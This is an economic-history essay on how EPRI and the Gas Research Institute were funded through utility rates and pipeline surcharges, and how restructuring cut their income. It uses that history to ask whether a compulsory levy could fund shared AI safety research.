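# Research funded through utility bills: EPRI, the Gas Research Institute, and whether a similar levy could pay for shared AI safety research

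## Why companies underfund shared research, and how utility regulation changed that

From the 1970s on, American electricity and gas companies funded much of their joint research through their customers' bills. Electric utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 and funded it through voluntary dues, which they mostly recovered from their customers. The Gas Research Institute (GRI), founded in 1976, was funded by a federally approved surcharge on pipeline gas, a separate charge for research added to the approved price. Competition sharply cut EPRI's income in the 1990s and had ended GRI's surcharge by 2004.

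AI safety research has a similar funding problem. It can help every company that builds AI systems, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. One possible remedy is a levy, a compulsory payment by an industry's firms or customers towards a shared purpose. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete with one another, and no regulator sets their prices. Whether a levy could fund shared safety research therefore depends on how much the utilities' arrangement relied on monopoly.

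### How a commission turns costs into prices

For most of the twentieth century an American utility was usually the only seller in its territory, and a public commission decided what it could charge. Its customers are called ratepayers because they pay rates that the commission has approved. State commissions set the rates of local utilities, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate gas pipelines and wholesale electricity. FERC's *Cost-of-Service Rates Manual* (1999) describes the usual method: the commission adds up what it costs the company to provide the service, including a reasonable return on its investment, and approves rates that should bring in that total. In NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the association of state regulators, the sum is essentially this:

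required revenue = (allowed rate of return × rate base) + operating expenses + depreciation + taxes

The rate base is the company's investment in plant, less the part that customers have paid back through depreciation. FERC calculates the return for a hypothetical pipeline with a rate base of about $532 million. Debt at 8.25% interest finances 70% of it, and shareholders, who get an allowed return of 14%, finance the rest. The blended rate is 9.975%, so customers pay about $53 million a year for the use of the capital, plus running costs.

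Suppose a utility needs $500 million a year and sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours, so its average price is 10 cents. It joins a research institute with dues of $1 million a year, and the commission accepts the dues as an operating expense. The price rises to 10.02 cents, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $2 more. The utility's profit doesn't change, because it comes from the return on the rate base, and the dues are an operating expense. Utilities could also profit from some research. According to GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the auditing arm of Congress, they could earn a fixed return on research projects that commissions let into the rate base, much as they would on a power station.

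A utility can still gain by dropping its research dues between rate cases. A commission sets rates using a recent year of costs, adjusted for changes it can already measure, and those rates normally stay in place until the next case, so the utility keeps the saving until then. A surcharge can prevent this because the company recovers its actual spending outside the general rate case, and an annual reconciliation corrects any error in the forecast. NARUC points out, however, that a company with guaranteed recovery has less reason to watch the cost.

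### What it takes for research to count as a cost

Commissions do not let companies pass every cost on to customers. They generally ask whether the company spent the money prudently and, for physical assets such as power plants, whether the asset is in use and useful to customers. If they refuse a cost, the shareholders bear it.

Regulators may refuse to let a company recover costs from its customers even if the spending was prudent. The *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development* (1985), in the *Energy Law Journal*, describes how the Natural Gas Pipeline Company of America tried to recover about $12.7 million in costs from three abandoned projects to find new gas: a coal gasification plant, a project to liquefy gas off Iran, and the largest, a plan to bring gas south from Alaska. FERC agreed that the company had acted prudently in looking for new supplies during a severe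 shortage, but refused recovery on the ground that the projects had ended so early that customers had not benefited and could not reasonably have expected to. The company appealed. These were supply ventures more than laboratory work, but the same reasoning could make research costs hard to recover, because a good deal of sensible research ends early and without results.

Regulators can deal with that risk by approving a research programme and its cost before anyone spends the money. FERC set up such a procedure for gas pipelines in 1977, and a version is still in force. *Limited Rate Changes*, in the online federal code (eCFR), allows a research organisation supported by several companies to file one application for its whole programme. The organisation must submit a five-year plan at least 180 days before the plan begins, relate the objectives to the interests of ratepayers, and give enough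 detail for FERC to judge the chance of success. The spending must be "valid, justifiable, and reasonable". FERC then has 120 days to accept the plan, accept part of it, reject it, or schedule a hearing or a later decision. Approval of the programme covers every member company's contribution, so a pipeline knows before it pays that it may include the cost in its rates.

Charles Stalon, then a FERC commissioner, told a gas research conference in 1984 that regulatory agencies "are not designed to make good decisions on research funding". According to the *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development*, he thought adversarial hearings were a poor way to bring experts together and that agencies tended to define costs and benefits too narrowly.

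### Public goods, free riders and the decision to pay

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot easily keep others from using. Published research comes close. If one utility pays for a better way to find cracks in a reactor vessel and publishes the method, every other reactor owner can use it without making it less useful to the first. A company that uses the method without helping to pay for it is a free rider. Patents and secrecy let companies keep some results to themselves, and they readily fund that kind of research. They underfund research whose results they cannot keep to themselves or that ought to be shared.

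A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows where rate regulation comes in. For each dollar that a firm adds to a research pool, let b be the firm's own gain from the extra research, r its loss because rivals gain too, and p its pass-through, the share of the dollar that it recovers from customers. The dollar then costs the firm 1 − p and brings in b − r, so the firm contributes if

b − r > 1 − p

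If 100 utilities each gain 5 cents from every dollar in the pool, a dollar of research is worth $5 to the industry. But each firm gets back only 5 cents of every dollar it contributes, so b is 0.05.

| Situation | b − r | 1 − p | Does the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery from customers, no loss to rivals | 0.05 | 1.00 | No |
| Full recovery (p = 1), no loss to rivals | 0.05 | 0 | Yes |
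| 90% recovery (p = 0.9), no loss to rivals | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Full recovery, but rivals' gains cost the firm 6 cents | −0.01 | 0 | No |

With r at zero, the firm pays only if it recovers more than 95 cents of each dollar, so it would pay if the commission allowed the whole cost but not if it allowed only nine-tenths. Real firms differ in what they gain, so an industry's contributions would probably shrink gradually as p falls.

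Full recovery also has a weakness. At p = 1, the firm will support any research that benefits it at all, whether each dollar spent returns $5 to the industry or 10 cents. Ratepayers provide the money and cannot switch to another utility, so someone has to judge on their behalf whether the research is worth funding. That is why the commission's review matters, even if commissions are not very good at it.

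The history only partly fits the model. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, a late-1990s essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the telephone monopoly could include the cost of Bell Labs in its customers' rates, an arrangement that produced the transistor and radio astronomy. Electric utilities also had regulated rates, yet for many years they spent very little on research. Even in the 1990s, some spent as little as 0.2% of sales, compared with 8 to 10% in pharmaceuticals, telecommunications and computing. Part of that gap probably reflects research that equipment makers did and utilities paid for through equipment prices. Full cost recovery thus made research nearly free to the utility but gave it little reason to want any. A gain of 5 cents on a dollar, as in the model, is easy to ignore, and a little pressure from a legislature or a cautious commission could tip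 the decision either way.

### What competition changed

Restructuring is the change from regulated monopoly supply to competing suppliers that use shared pipelines and wires. It began with gas, when Congress started to deregulate the price at the well in 1978. In 1985, FERC's Order 436 invited pipelines to carry anyone's gas on equal terms, under a programme that GAO (1987) described as voluntary. Buyers quickly turned to other sellers. Figures in FERC's *Order No. 636* (1992) show that the pipelines' own sales fell from about 92% of the gas they delivered in 1984 to 21% in 1990. That order required pipelines to sell transport separately from gas. In FERC's podcast interview *Anna Cochrane* (2017), a senior official recalls that they generally left the sales business afterwards. In electricity, the Energy Policy Act of 1992 encouraged new companies to generate power for the wholesale market,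 and FERC's *Order No. 888* (1996) required utilities to open their transmission lines to other sellers on the terms they gave themselves. By early 1998, GAO counted at least 17 states with plans to restructure their retail markets.

Competition makes it harder for a utility to recover its research dues from customers. Where the market sets the price of power, a utility cannot add the dues to its bills and expect customers to stay. Even where a commission still approves the rate, the company may not be able to collect all of it. The approved rate for a gas pipeline is a maximum, and FERC lets the pipeline discount it to keep a customer, down to the average variable cost of the service. Suppose the approved rate is 50 cents, including one cent for research, and a large customer has an offer of 45 cents elsewhere. If the pipeline matches the offer, the 5-cent discount may wipe out the research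 charge, and in any case no specific cent of the customer's payment is for research anymore.

Competition also raises r. A monopoly in Ohio loses nothing when a monopoly in Georgia learns to run its plants more cheaply. Once the two sell in the same market, the Georgia company can use that knowledge to undercut the Ohio company, and if every seller's costs fall together, much of the saving goes to customers through lower prices. Some research managers and officials suggested to GAO that all electricity entering the transmission system should carry a compulsory charge, so that companies could not gain an edge by not funding research.

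Spending changed as the model predicts. GAO found that electric utilities cut their research by about a third between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million a year. Most of that cut came before Order 888, and research managers said companies were saving wherever they could to prepare for competition. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 38 expected further cuts and 2 expected increases. Many were also moving from joint and long-term projects to private work with a quick payback. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology reports a sharper shift from 1995 to 1996, when private electric and gas companies cut basic research by two-thirds but spent more on development. Either a fall in p or a rise in r could have produced this pattern, since private projects have a much larger b and can survive both kinds of change, and the figures do not show which mattered more.

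### Who bears a charge when prices are free

Without a commission, p depends on how buyers and sellers respond to price. Economists measure the response by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that goes with a 1% change in price. McGraw Hill's *Elasticity and tax incidence*, a textbook note, derives the division of a tax from two elasticities, and the steps are short. A charge of T on each unit opens a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers keep. The rise in the buyers' price plus the fall in the sellers' receipts must equal T. Both sides end up trading the same, smaller quantity. For a given percentage fall in quantity, the buyers' price has to rise in proportion to 1/E<sub>d</sub>, where E<sub>d</sub> is the elasticity of demand (ignoring its minus sign), and the sellers' receipts have to fall in proportion to 1/E<sub>s</sub>, where E<sub>s</sub> is the elasticity of supply.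 Hence:

buyers' share of the charge = E<sub>s</sub> / (E<sub>s</sub> + E<sub>d</sub>)

Whichever side finds it harder to walk away pays more. It makes no difference which side hands over the money.

When a charge applies to all electricity, buyers bear most of it, because households cut their use only slightly when the price rises a little, and they cannot buy electricity without the charge. With made-up but plausible elasticities of 2 for supply and 0.2 for demand, buyers bear 2/2.2, or about 91%. If the same charge applies to only one seller among many, total demand for electricity is as inelastic as before, but demand for that seller's electricity is much more elastic because customers can buy the same thing from its rivals. If the elasticity the seller faces is 20, its customers bear 2/22, or about 9%, and the seller absorbs the rest. The share it can pass on approaches zero as the rivals'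 product becomes a perfect substitute.

The formula is exact only for small charges in a competitive market, and a seller with loyal customers or a distinctive product would do better than it predicts. The form of the charge also matters, because a flat annual fee does not raise the cost of serving one more customer. A competitive firm therefore has no immediate reason to raise its price and pays the fee out of profit. Under cost-of-service regulation, a utility would recover the same fee directly through its customers' rates.

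Only the sellers who volunteer bear the cost of voluntary contributions, so the essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposed requiring every supplier and carrier of electricity and gas to spend money on research. It estimated that a charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 0.5% of the average price of electricity, would raise about a billion dollars a year.

A frontier developer that funds shared safety research on its own would struggle to pass the cost on to customers, because no utility commission lets it recover the money through higher prices and its customers can switch to a competitor's model. If all developers had to pay in proportion to their sales, they could pass on much more of the cost, as long as customers could not switch to a supplier exempt from the charge.

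## EPRI: voluntary dues recovered from electricity customers

### The bargain of 1972

In 1965 a blackout cut off electricity across much of the northeastern United States. Utilities restored most of the power within 12 hours, but by EPRI's account, leaders in Congress worried for years that the country relied on a fragmented industry with no common planning or research. By 1971, according to its magazine, EPRI Journal (2022), Congress was considering a proposal for a new federal agency to do the research, funded by a tax on electricity.

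The industry proposed an independent research institute instead, and Chauncey Starr, who became EPRI's first president, presented the idea to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, which draws on interviews with EPRI managers in 1997, the industry would run a nonprofit organisation and fund it through dues, which the utilities would pass on to their customers. Congress accepted the plan. EPRI also inherited research projects from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of the investor-owned utilities. Committees that met only a few times a year had managed these projects. As the projected ten-year cost rose to several billion dollars, many utilities came to think the work needed full-time managers, so the tax proposal hastened a change that part of the industry already wanted.

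Customers would probably have paid under either plan, since a utility could expect to recover a tax through its rates much as it recovered dues. The main difference was that federal officials would have chosen the research under the tax, while the utilities chose it themselves under the dues. That gave the utilities as a group a strong reason to make EPRI succeed, although no law required any of them to join.

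The reason was weaker for a single utility. In the previous section's model, the threat adds a benefit to each contribution, equal to how much the contribution lowers the chance of a tax multiplied by what the tax would cost the company. Congress might have concluded that the voluntary plan had failed if one of the largest utilities had refused to pay, but it would hardly have noticed a refusal by a small rural cooperative. Such a threat should therefore work best on an industry with a few large firms, as long as they believe it. Frontier developers are closer to that position than the hundreds of utilities were.

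EPRI never got every utility to join. In a paper for its Advisory Council, EPRI (1981) counted 650 sponsors with about 70% of the country's generating capacity. The owners of the other 30% paid no dues, yet the government did not impose the threatened federal tax. Several accounts agree that the threat of federal action led to EPRI's creation, but it is harder to establish that the threat still kept members paying ten years later. By then most members could recover their dues from customers, which may have been enough to keep them paying.

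### From the dues formula to the customer's bill

EPRI's board, which the member utilities dominated, set the total budget and the formula for dividing it among members. Each utility's share depended on its number of customers, power generation and revenue, so large utilities paid far more than small ones for the same membership.

The trade associations began collecting the dues in 1973, when EPRI was recruiting its first members. EPRI Journal (1985) reports that EPRI planned to bill member utilities directly from 1986. It describes the old practice as an administrative convenience, but the practice may also have discouraged members from leaving, because a utility that wanted to stop paying had to tell an association that also included utilities that still paid.

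Investor-owned utilities needed their state commissions' approval to recover the dues from customers, but many municipal utilities and cooperatives set their own rates and could add the dues without outside approval. *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry* (Cohen and Sanyal, 2005) describes research as "essentially costless and riskless" for a regulated company whose commission allowed it to recover the dues.

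EPRI worked to keep the state commissions' support. It reserved seven of the 25 seats on its Advisory Council for state commissioners appointed by their national association, NARUC. In 1984 a NARUC committee reviewed how EPRI chose its contractors and reported favourably, although it wanted EPRI to open more of the work to competitive bids. The commissioners on the Council also offered to make the case for research funding to other regulators. All this helped keep p, the pass-through in the model, close to 1.

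Members received all of EPRI's results in return for their dues and could send staff to the committees that advised on the programme. A utility that paid one-thousandth of the budget had the same access as the largest member. In 1981 EPRI was also still giving technical information to members of the public who asked for it, and Cohen and Sanyal note that it obtained no patents before 1990. Some products went mainly to members, who received nearly 90% of the 1,700 copies of software that EPRI distributed in 1984. But a utility could use much of the research without joining, so access to results cannot have been the main reason to join.

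In 1984, members paid $303 million. Counting affiliates, there were 524 members: 170 investor-owned companies, 143 municipal power agencies, 209 rural cooperatives and two federal power bodies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration. Membership had fallen from as many as 584 earlier in the decade to 497 in 1983, and most of the increase in 1984 came from two large cooperatives that joined along with the local utilities they supplied. Despite these changes, the members' share of the country's electricity stayed at around 70%.

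EPRI surveyed more than 400 utility chief executives in 1984, and their strong support for a major increase in research funding startled its board. But EPRI Journal (1984) warned that members would resist any large rise in the dues formula. Budgets nevertheless grew for most of EPRI's first two decades. In a typical year, 15 to 30% of its projects were new. At its peak, the membership owned about 90% of American generating capacity.

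Some of EPRI's results saved its members money. EPRI estimated that a metal sleeve for repairing wooden poles in place saved about $850 a pole. At 20,000 kits a month and a saving of $40 to $50 on each, a kit for detecting PCBs, a toxic contaminant, in transformer oil would have been worth around $10 million a year. But the National Academies describe a concern from the same decade that, in some areas, only about a tenth of the results came into wide use within three to five years. The figure does not prove waste, because much research fails or takes longer than that to become useful, but it is consistent with the weakness of full cost recovery.

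### The decline of the 1990s

As competition approached, EPRI's income and the utilities' other research spending both fell quickly. The best contemporary evidence comes from GAO, which reported to Congress in 1996 and updated part of the work in 1998. GAO combined the utilities' financial filings with federal budgets, contacted research managers at 80 companies, and examined 11 large research programmes run by nine states. This let it report both how much managers were cutting and why.

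Utility research spending fell by a third in three years, from $708 million in 1993, according to *Electric Utilities Making Major Cuts in R&D Spending*, a summary of GAO's first report by Fleishman, a lawyer. Contributions to EPRI fell 29% in two years, from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, both in 1995 dollars. Over that period, 12 of the 80 companies left EPRI, while most of the others stayed and paid less. A fixed formula would not have let them pay less, so EPRI had presumably begun to relax it by then.

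Cohen and Sanyal report that EPRI's budget fell by 71%, but that figure is questionable. It probably came from GAO's numbers, in which contributions fell *to* 71% of their earlier level, a drop of 29%.

The managers' explanations fit the model well. Fleishman reports that they worried about rivals using joint research without paying for it, and some independent power producers could do so. Companies cut back long-term work, including research on advanced gas turbines, coal gasification and new fuel cells. State programmes also shrank, from $83 million to $58 million, partly because they depended on utility money.

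In 1992 NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, recommended that utilities spend 1% of their revenue on research, but nobody enforced the recommendation and it evidently made little difference. Only six of 112 investor-owned utilities reached that level in 1993, and all six then made substantial cuts. The average in 1994 was 0.3%.

The original threat that Congress would set up a large new research agency and tax electricity to pay for it had also become less credible. Congress cut the Department of Energy's electricity research by about 30% between 1995 and 1998 to reduce the federal budget, so a utility that left EPRI in 1996 had little reason to fear such an agency or tax.

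EPRI's decline continued for years after GAO's count. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, used its annual reports to trace a marked fall in collaborative research between 1993 and 2003. They also found that utilities' research spending had fallen much faster than their total spending, so general cost-cutting cannot explain the whole drop. But research seemed to have become more productive after liberalisation, and they could not establish whether utilities had spent too much before or too little afterwards. They worried most about basic research, since a lasting cut there could hold back radical new technology long after customers had received the savings.

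### Estimating the effect of restructuring

These figures don't show how much of the fall was due to competition. Utilities might have cut research in the mid-1990s anyway, for instance because fuel was cheap or they were building fewer plants. But states moved towards competition at different speeds, so economists could compare utilities that faced it early with those that did not.

Cohen and Sanyal did this with about 190 investor-owned utilities from 1989 to 1997. In more than a quarter of their observations, the company spent nothing on research, so they estimated one equation for whether a company did any research and another for how much it spent if it did. Companies were more likely to do research if they were large and if their state commission had a record of active reform, and less likely if they relied on hydroelectric power or had a merger pending.

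Their simplest test compared the change in research spending after the Energy Policy Act of 1992 among utilities in states that had at least begun to look into deregulation by 1996 with the change among utilities elsewhere. If other influences affected both groups equally, the difference between the two changes is the effect of moving towards deregulation. The estimate was −0.202 on a logarithmic scale, which means that utilities in the deregulating states spent about 18% less than they otherwise would have (e<sup>−0.202</sup> ≈ 0.82).

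The 18% estimate could be too low or too high. The 1992 Act opened wholesale markets everywhere, and by early 1998 every state had at least considered retail reform, so managers in the comparison states were probably cutting as well. That would make the true effect larger than 18%. But states with high electricity prices had more reason to deregulate, and their utilities were under pressure to save money whatever the legislature did, which would make the true effect smaller.

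Cohen and Sanyal then split deregulation into several parts and found mixed results. Utilities in states whose characteristics made deregulation more likely spent less on research. Yet each step a state took toward deregulation, from opening an inquiry to passing a law, was associated with more research spending, as was a larger share of customers free to choose a supplier. For Texas Utilities, which spent $12.8 million a year, one such step added about $4 million. A one-unit rise in the probability of deregulation cut spending by $6.3 million, although the size of a unit is unclear from the paper. Cohen and Sanyal concluded that uncertainty caused much of the decline in research spending and that full competition might partly reverse it.

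Four years later, *Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen 2009), using data for 1990 to 2000, again found that utilities made large cuts to research spending very early, sometimes when they merely expected restructuring. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when states passed their laws. But more competition was now associated with less research, so Sanyal and Cohen withdrew the more hopeful half of their earlier conclusion. In total, research spending fell by 78.6% after a state restructured its market.

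That number probably overstates how much research was lost. The earlier paper stops at 1997 because, around 1998, some of the biggest spenders sold their power stations and moved research into affiliates that did not report to FERC. In the FERC data, research that moved looks the same as research that ended. Both papers also measure a utility's whole research budget, of which EPRI's dues were only one part. Both find that expected competition reduced research, but they reach different conclusions about whether actual competition did, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the years and method used.

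GAO's figures don't show whether companies cut research because they could no longer recover the cost or because rivals would gain from it, but the timing of the cuts helps answer that question. Many came while commissions still set retail rates and could still allow the dues, so a collapse in cost recovery cannot directly explain them. But research takes years to pay off, and a manager in 1994 had to think about a market in which the neighbouring utility would be a competitor. Some companies may also have cut research to keep the savings until their next rate case.

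### Selling research by the project

EPRI responded by letting members choose which projects to pay for. In 1997, according to the National Academies, staff and advisory committees drew up a menu of projects and estimated each one's likely number of users, benefits, costs and chance of success. The board approved the list only in principle, and a project went ahead if enough companies bought a share in it. The price of a share depended on how many companies joined and sometimes on their size. Companies that did not buy a share did not receive the project's results. Only about a tenth of the members still supported all or most of the programme.

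EPRI also promised to deliver results to buyers at an agreed price and date, and it ran demonstrations only if the host company paid a major share of the cost. Its managers thought these practices had largely solved the old problem of results that nobody used.

Withholding the results changes the decision that each company faces. Under the old system, a utility that stopped paying lost only the small amount of research that its own dues had bought. Under the new one it loses the whole result. It should therefore buy if

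V > (1 − p) × C / n

where V is the value of the results to that company, C is the cost of the project and n is the number of equal shares. The term r, the loss from helping rivals, mostly disappears, because rivals that do not pay get nothing and rivals that do pay would usually have had the results anyway.

Suppose a project costs $1 million and 20 utilities could use it. The results are worth $80,000 each to 13 of them and $40,000 each to the other seven, or $1.32 million in total. None of the utilities can recover the cost from customers. If the results are open to all and their value grows in proportion to the budget, a utility that contributes $50,000 pays for 5% of the work and gets back at most $4,000, so nobody contributes. If EPRI withholds the results from non-buyers, the 13 can split the cost at about $77,000 each and come out slightly ahead. This prevents free riding, and the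 project goes ahead without help from a commission.

But seven utilities go without results that would be worth a combined $280,000 to them and would cost almost nothing to share. And if one of the 13 drops out, the price for the rest rises to about $83,000, more than the results are worth to any of them, so the project fails even though its total value exceeds its cost. EPRI could lower that risk by charging companies according to size, if size was a fair guide to what each would gain.

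Long-term and risky projects do badly under such a system, as EPRI's managers admitted. A buyer in 1997 could not know what a result due in 2010 would be worth to it, or even whether it would still own power stations by then. To protect some of this work, the board set aside about 12% of the overall budget for what it called strategic research, in effect a small tax within a voluntary scheme. Half went to the business units that ran the ordinary programmes, and half to a separate unit for speculative work. When an idea looked practical, a business unit could develop it if it found members willing to pay.

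Competition pushed EPRI towards short-term work, but the shift began while the utilities' monopolies were still secure. In 1981, EPRI told its Advisory Council that it had made a major shift from its original long-term focus to technical problems that needed answers soon. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, EPRI had always favoured applied research, partly because practical engineers dominated it. Selling research by the project later strengthened this tendency.

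Withholding accident-prevention research from companies that don't pay for it may also harm people who had no say in whether those companies bought it. The same would be true of AI safety research, so although withholding results best protected EPRI's income, it would be hard to defend for findings that every developer ought to use.

### What members pay for now

EPRI still works in much the same way. Its *Information, Communication and Cyber Security (ICCS) Quick Reference Guide* sets out the current rules for the 2025 programme. Members choose from an annual portfolio and can add supplemental projects, which deal with narrower problems and may have only one funder. For ICCS research, the price depends on the peak load on a utility's transmission system in the previous year. A project's funders receive its results at no further charge, while everyone else has to buy or license them.

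If a member spends $100,000 on the portfolio, $25,000 can go into an account for supplemental projects that the member chooses. EPRI takes 12%, or $12,000, for long-term work, usually with goals more than five to ten years away. Any member that funds at least one research programme in a given year can use all of that year's long-term results. This part of the budget therefore still follows the original arrangement and still allows free riding, since a company that buys one small programme gets the same long-term research as one that buys thirty.

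The protected share applies only to the portfolio, so it is a smaller share of EPRI's total spending. EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* list $34.5 million for long-term "technology innovation" in 2024, about 7% of total spending.

A price list in the files of the Kentucky Public Service Commission shows EPRI's prices for East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which relies heavily on coal and gas. In 2025, the last year of a three-year commitment, the cooperative had to pay at least $250,000 for research outside the nuclear programme. Spread over the 12,969 gigawatt-hours that EPRI uses to set part of its prices, that minimum comes to about 19 cents a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours annually.

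Most of the power-station programmes cost the cooperative $36,810 each, 15% below the posted price. It could also buy parts of some programmes. The whole programme on overhead transmission lines cost $162,822, while its project on lightning and grounding cost $17,096. An interest group on eels, which can die in the turbines and water intakes of power plants, cost $14,000.

The cooperative chose research related to its equipment. The list marks the programmes on boilers, high-pressure piping, water treatment, coal by-products and groundwater as funded, but still shows a price beside those on air quality and the health of nearby communities. Other utilities may well pay for those, and one buyer's list is weak evidence about the whole membership. Still, a cooperative has an obvious reason to prefer research that makes boilers last longer, which saves its own customers money, over health research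 that would mostly benefit other people.

Kentucky never opened its retail electricity market to competition, so the cooperative can still ask the commission to let it recover such costs from customers. The same is true of utilities in many other states. So EPRI survived partly because of its new method of funding, and probably also because restructuring stopped partway. If every member had lost its regulated customers, far fewer might have kept buying EPRI's research.

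EPRI's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's page *Electric Power Research Institute Inc*, show revenue of $407 million in 2015, almost the same in 2021, and $503 million in 2024. The 2024 figure includes investment income and gains from selling assets. The audited accounts, which list most of those items separately, give revenue of $491.7 million for that year. EPRI spent $514.7 million in 2024, so it drew on its reserves.

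Membership brought in $238.5 million, less than half of the audited revenue. Supplemental work, meaning projects that particular funders order, brought in slightly more, $250.2 million, including $34.4 million in government contracts and grants. It also accounted for nearly 90% of the revenue growth between 2023 and 2024, while membership revenue rose by less than 1%.

EPRI's membership has also changed. By 1997 about a fifth of the independent power producers had joined. EPRI now has members in more than 38 countries besides the United States, including government agencies, regulators and businesses that are not utilities. Its revenue figures do not separate these newer members from American utilities, so their share of the recovery cannot be calculated. Its research subjects have changed less. Two recent initiatives, on low-carbon energy and on preparing the power system for climate change,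 accounted for about 7% of spending in 2024, compared with 35% for nuclear power.

Inflation makes a larger difference than any of this. The table converts EPRI's income into 2024 dollars with the American consumer price index.

| Year | Income counted | As reported | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Planned programme support | $270 million | $880 million |
| 1984 | Payments by members | $303 million | $910 million |
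| 1994 | Membership contributions | $424 million (1995 dollars) | $870 million |
| 1996 | Membership contributions | $300 million (1995 dollars) | $620 million |
| 2024 | Membership | $239 million | $240 million |
| 2024 | Membership and supplemental work, without government money | $454 million | $450 million |

The categories do not match perfectly, because members now pay separately, through supplemental projects, for some research that the old dues might have covered. In real terms, EPRI's funders provide only about half as much as members did in 1994 on the broader count, and little more than a quarter on the narrower one. Yet EPRI Journal (2009) put the members' share of American electricity at more than 90%, as high as at its peak. Each utility can now belong to EPRI while paying for only a small part of its work.

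## The Gas Research Institute: a federally approved charge on each unit of gas

EPRI depended on each utility's willingness to pay. The gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute (GRI) four years after EPRI, and GRI's funding was much less voluntary. Each year GRI asked federal regulators to approve its programme. If they did, every member pipeline company added the same small charge to each unit of gas it carried. From 1978 to 1992 that charge supplied nearly all of GRI's income.

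### The gas shortage and the founding of GRI

In the mid-1970s natural gas supplied about a third of the country's energy, and it was scarce. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, controlled the price producers could charge interstate pipelines. A low price encouraged people to burn gas and gave producers little reason to drill for more. Demand outgrew supply from the late 1960s, and in the 1970s pipelines had to cut deliveries to customers. The Commission responded by ordering an increase in the price of newly produced gas from 52 cents to $1.42 per thousand cubic feet, according to a Senate Commerce Committee hearing record, *Revised Rates for New Natural Gas* (1976). Research was another possible response, since it might lead to ways of making gas from coal or to furnaces that used less gas.

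The industry already did some research jointly. Its trade association, the American Gas Association, began its first project in 1923 and had about 90 by 1976, according to Judge Van Pelt (1981) in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of Colorado v. FERC*, a ruling on GRI's funding. Individual pipelines also ran their own projects. According to FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), the Commission thought this work was too scattered to relieve the shortage, and found it hard to judge whether projects were reasonable when reviewing them one at a time. Pooling would help with both problems. It would also be fairer, because a better furnace would benefit gas customers everywhere, whichever pipeline's customers had paid for it.

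According to the same FERC document, the industry formed GRI in response to Order No. 566, which created the advance approval procedure. But GRI's founders incorporated it in Illinois on July 8, 1976, almost 11 months before the Commission issued the order on June 3, 1977. The order's docket number, RM76-17, suggests that the Commission had opened the proceeding in 1976, so the founders were probably responding to a proposal for the rule or to earlier encouragement. GRI applied for its first approval in 1977, and FERC had replaced the old commission by the time of the decision on March 22, 1978.

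In that decision, Opinion No. 11, FERC held that gas consumers should pay for GRI's research because they would benefit from it, and that the cost should be spread as evenly as possible over as much gas as possible. It said producers, pipelines and distributors should also pay, because they too had a stake in the results. In practice the money came from customers, and FERC later rejected proposals to make the pipelines' shareholders contribute.

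The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *How Natural Gas Users Became Dues-paying Members of the Club*, called the charge a "private tax". He objected that consumers had only one or two seats on a large advisory panel, and he asked what the industry would do with an invention that reduced gas sales. Municipal gas distributors had warned FERC that a single research body could harm competition, and FERC replied that the Energy Department's oversight would deal with any problems. FERC also thought that pipeline companies, like consumers, wanted more gas at the lowest practicable cost. That was plausible during a shortage, but a pipeline company with plenty of gas and half-empty pipes wants to sell more, while its existing customers mainly want low prices. Ten years later, industrial customers took that conflict to court.

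### One funding year

By March 1979 GRI had 190 members: 28 interstate pipelines, 136 distribution companies, 24 municipal utilities and two associates. Its staff planned the programme and hired laboratories, universities and companies to do all of the research. Its income depended on the interstate pipelines, because FERC regulated their rates and they delivered gas to most of the other members.

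The approval process for each year's funding began the previous spring. The Gas Research Institute (1991) reported that its board approved the 1992 programme on April 4, 1991 and that the institute filed the plan with FERC on June 3. The filing covered one year's spending in detail and the next five years in outline. FERC's staff then reviewed it and published a report. The schedule was tight. According to a Federal Register notice, *Gas Research Institute; Annual Application* (1994), GRI filed on June 8, the staff report was due by July 28, everyone else's comments by August 12 and GRI's reply by August 26. FERC had to decide in time for the new charge to start on January 1.

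*Report of the Research and Development Committee* (Broadstone, Decker, Buck and colleagues, 1980) describes the review of GRI's 1980 programme. The committee was made up of energy lawyers, and its chairman, Broadstone, also represented GRI in court. FERC's staff and a Department of Energy advisory board studied the application at length and recommended approval, and FERC adopted most of their suggestions. It also told its staff to find out why GRI's administrative costs were rising. California wanted equipment manufacturers to pay a larger share of project costs. A neighbourhood group from Charlottesville, Virginia, representing low-income consumers, argued that consumers had too little influence over GRI. FERC disagreed, but repeated that the consumer representatives on GRI's advisory bodies must have a real chance to take part.

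On October 2, 1979 FERC approved the programme with minor exceptions. To set the charge, it divided the money GRI needed by the amount of gas that would pay:

$55,395,000 ÷ 11,486 billion cubic feet ≈ 0.48 cents per thousand cubic feet

The gas industry abbreviates a thousand cubic feet as Mcf, from the Roman numeral M. An average household that used gas for heating, cooling and hot water burned 125 Mcf a year, so the charge added about 60 cents to its annual bill.

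Once FERC had approved the charge, each member pipeline filed new rates that included it. Under FERC accounting guidance that took effect in 1979, a pipeline that recorded the charge as revenue also had to record an equal debt to GRI and an equal research expense. The revenue and the expense cancelled out, so the charge left the pipeline's profit unchanged, which corresponds to a pass-through of 1 in the model.

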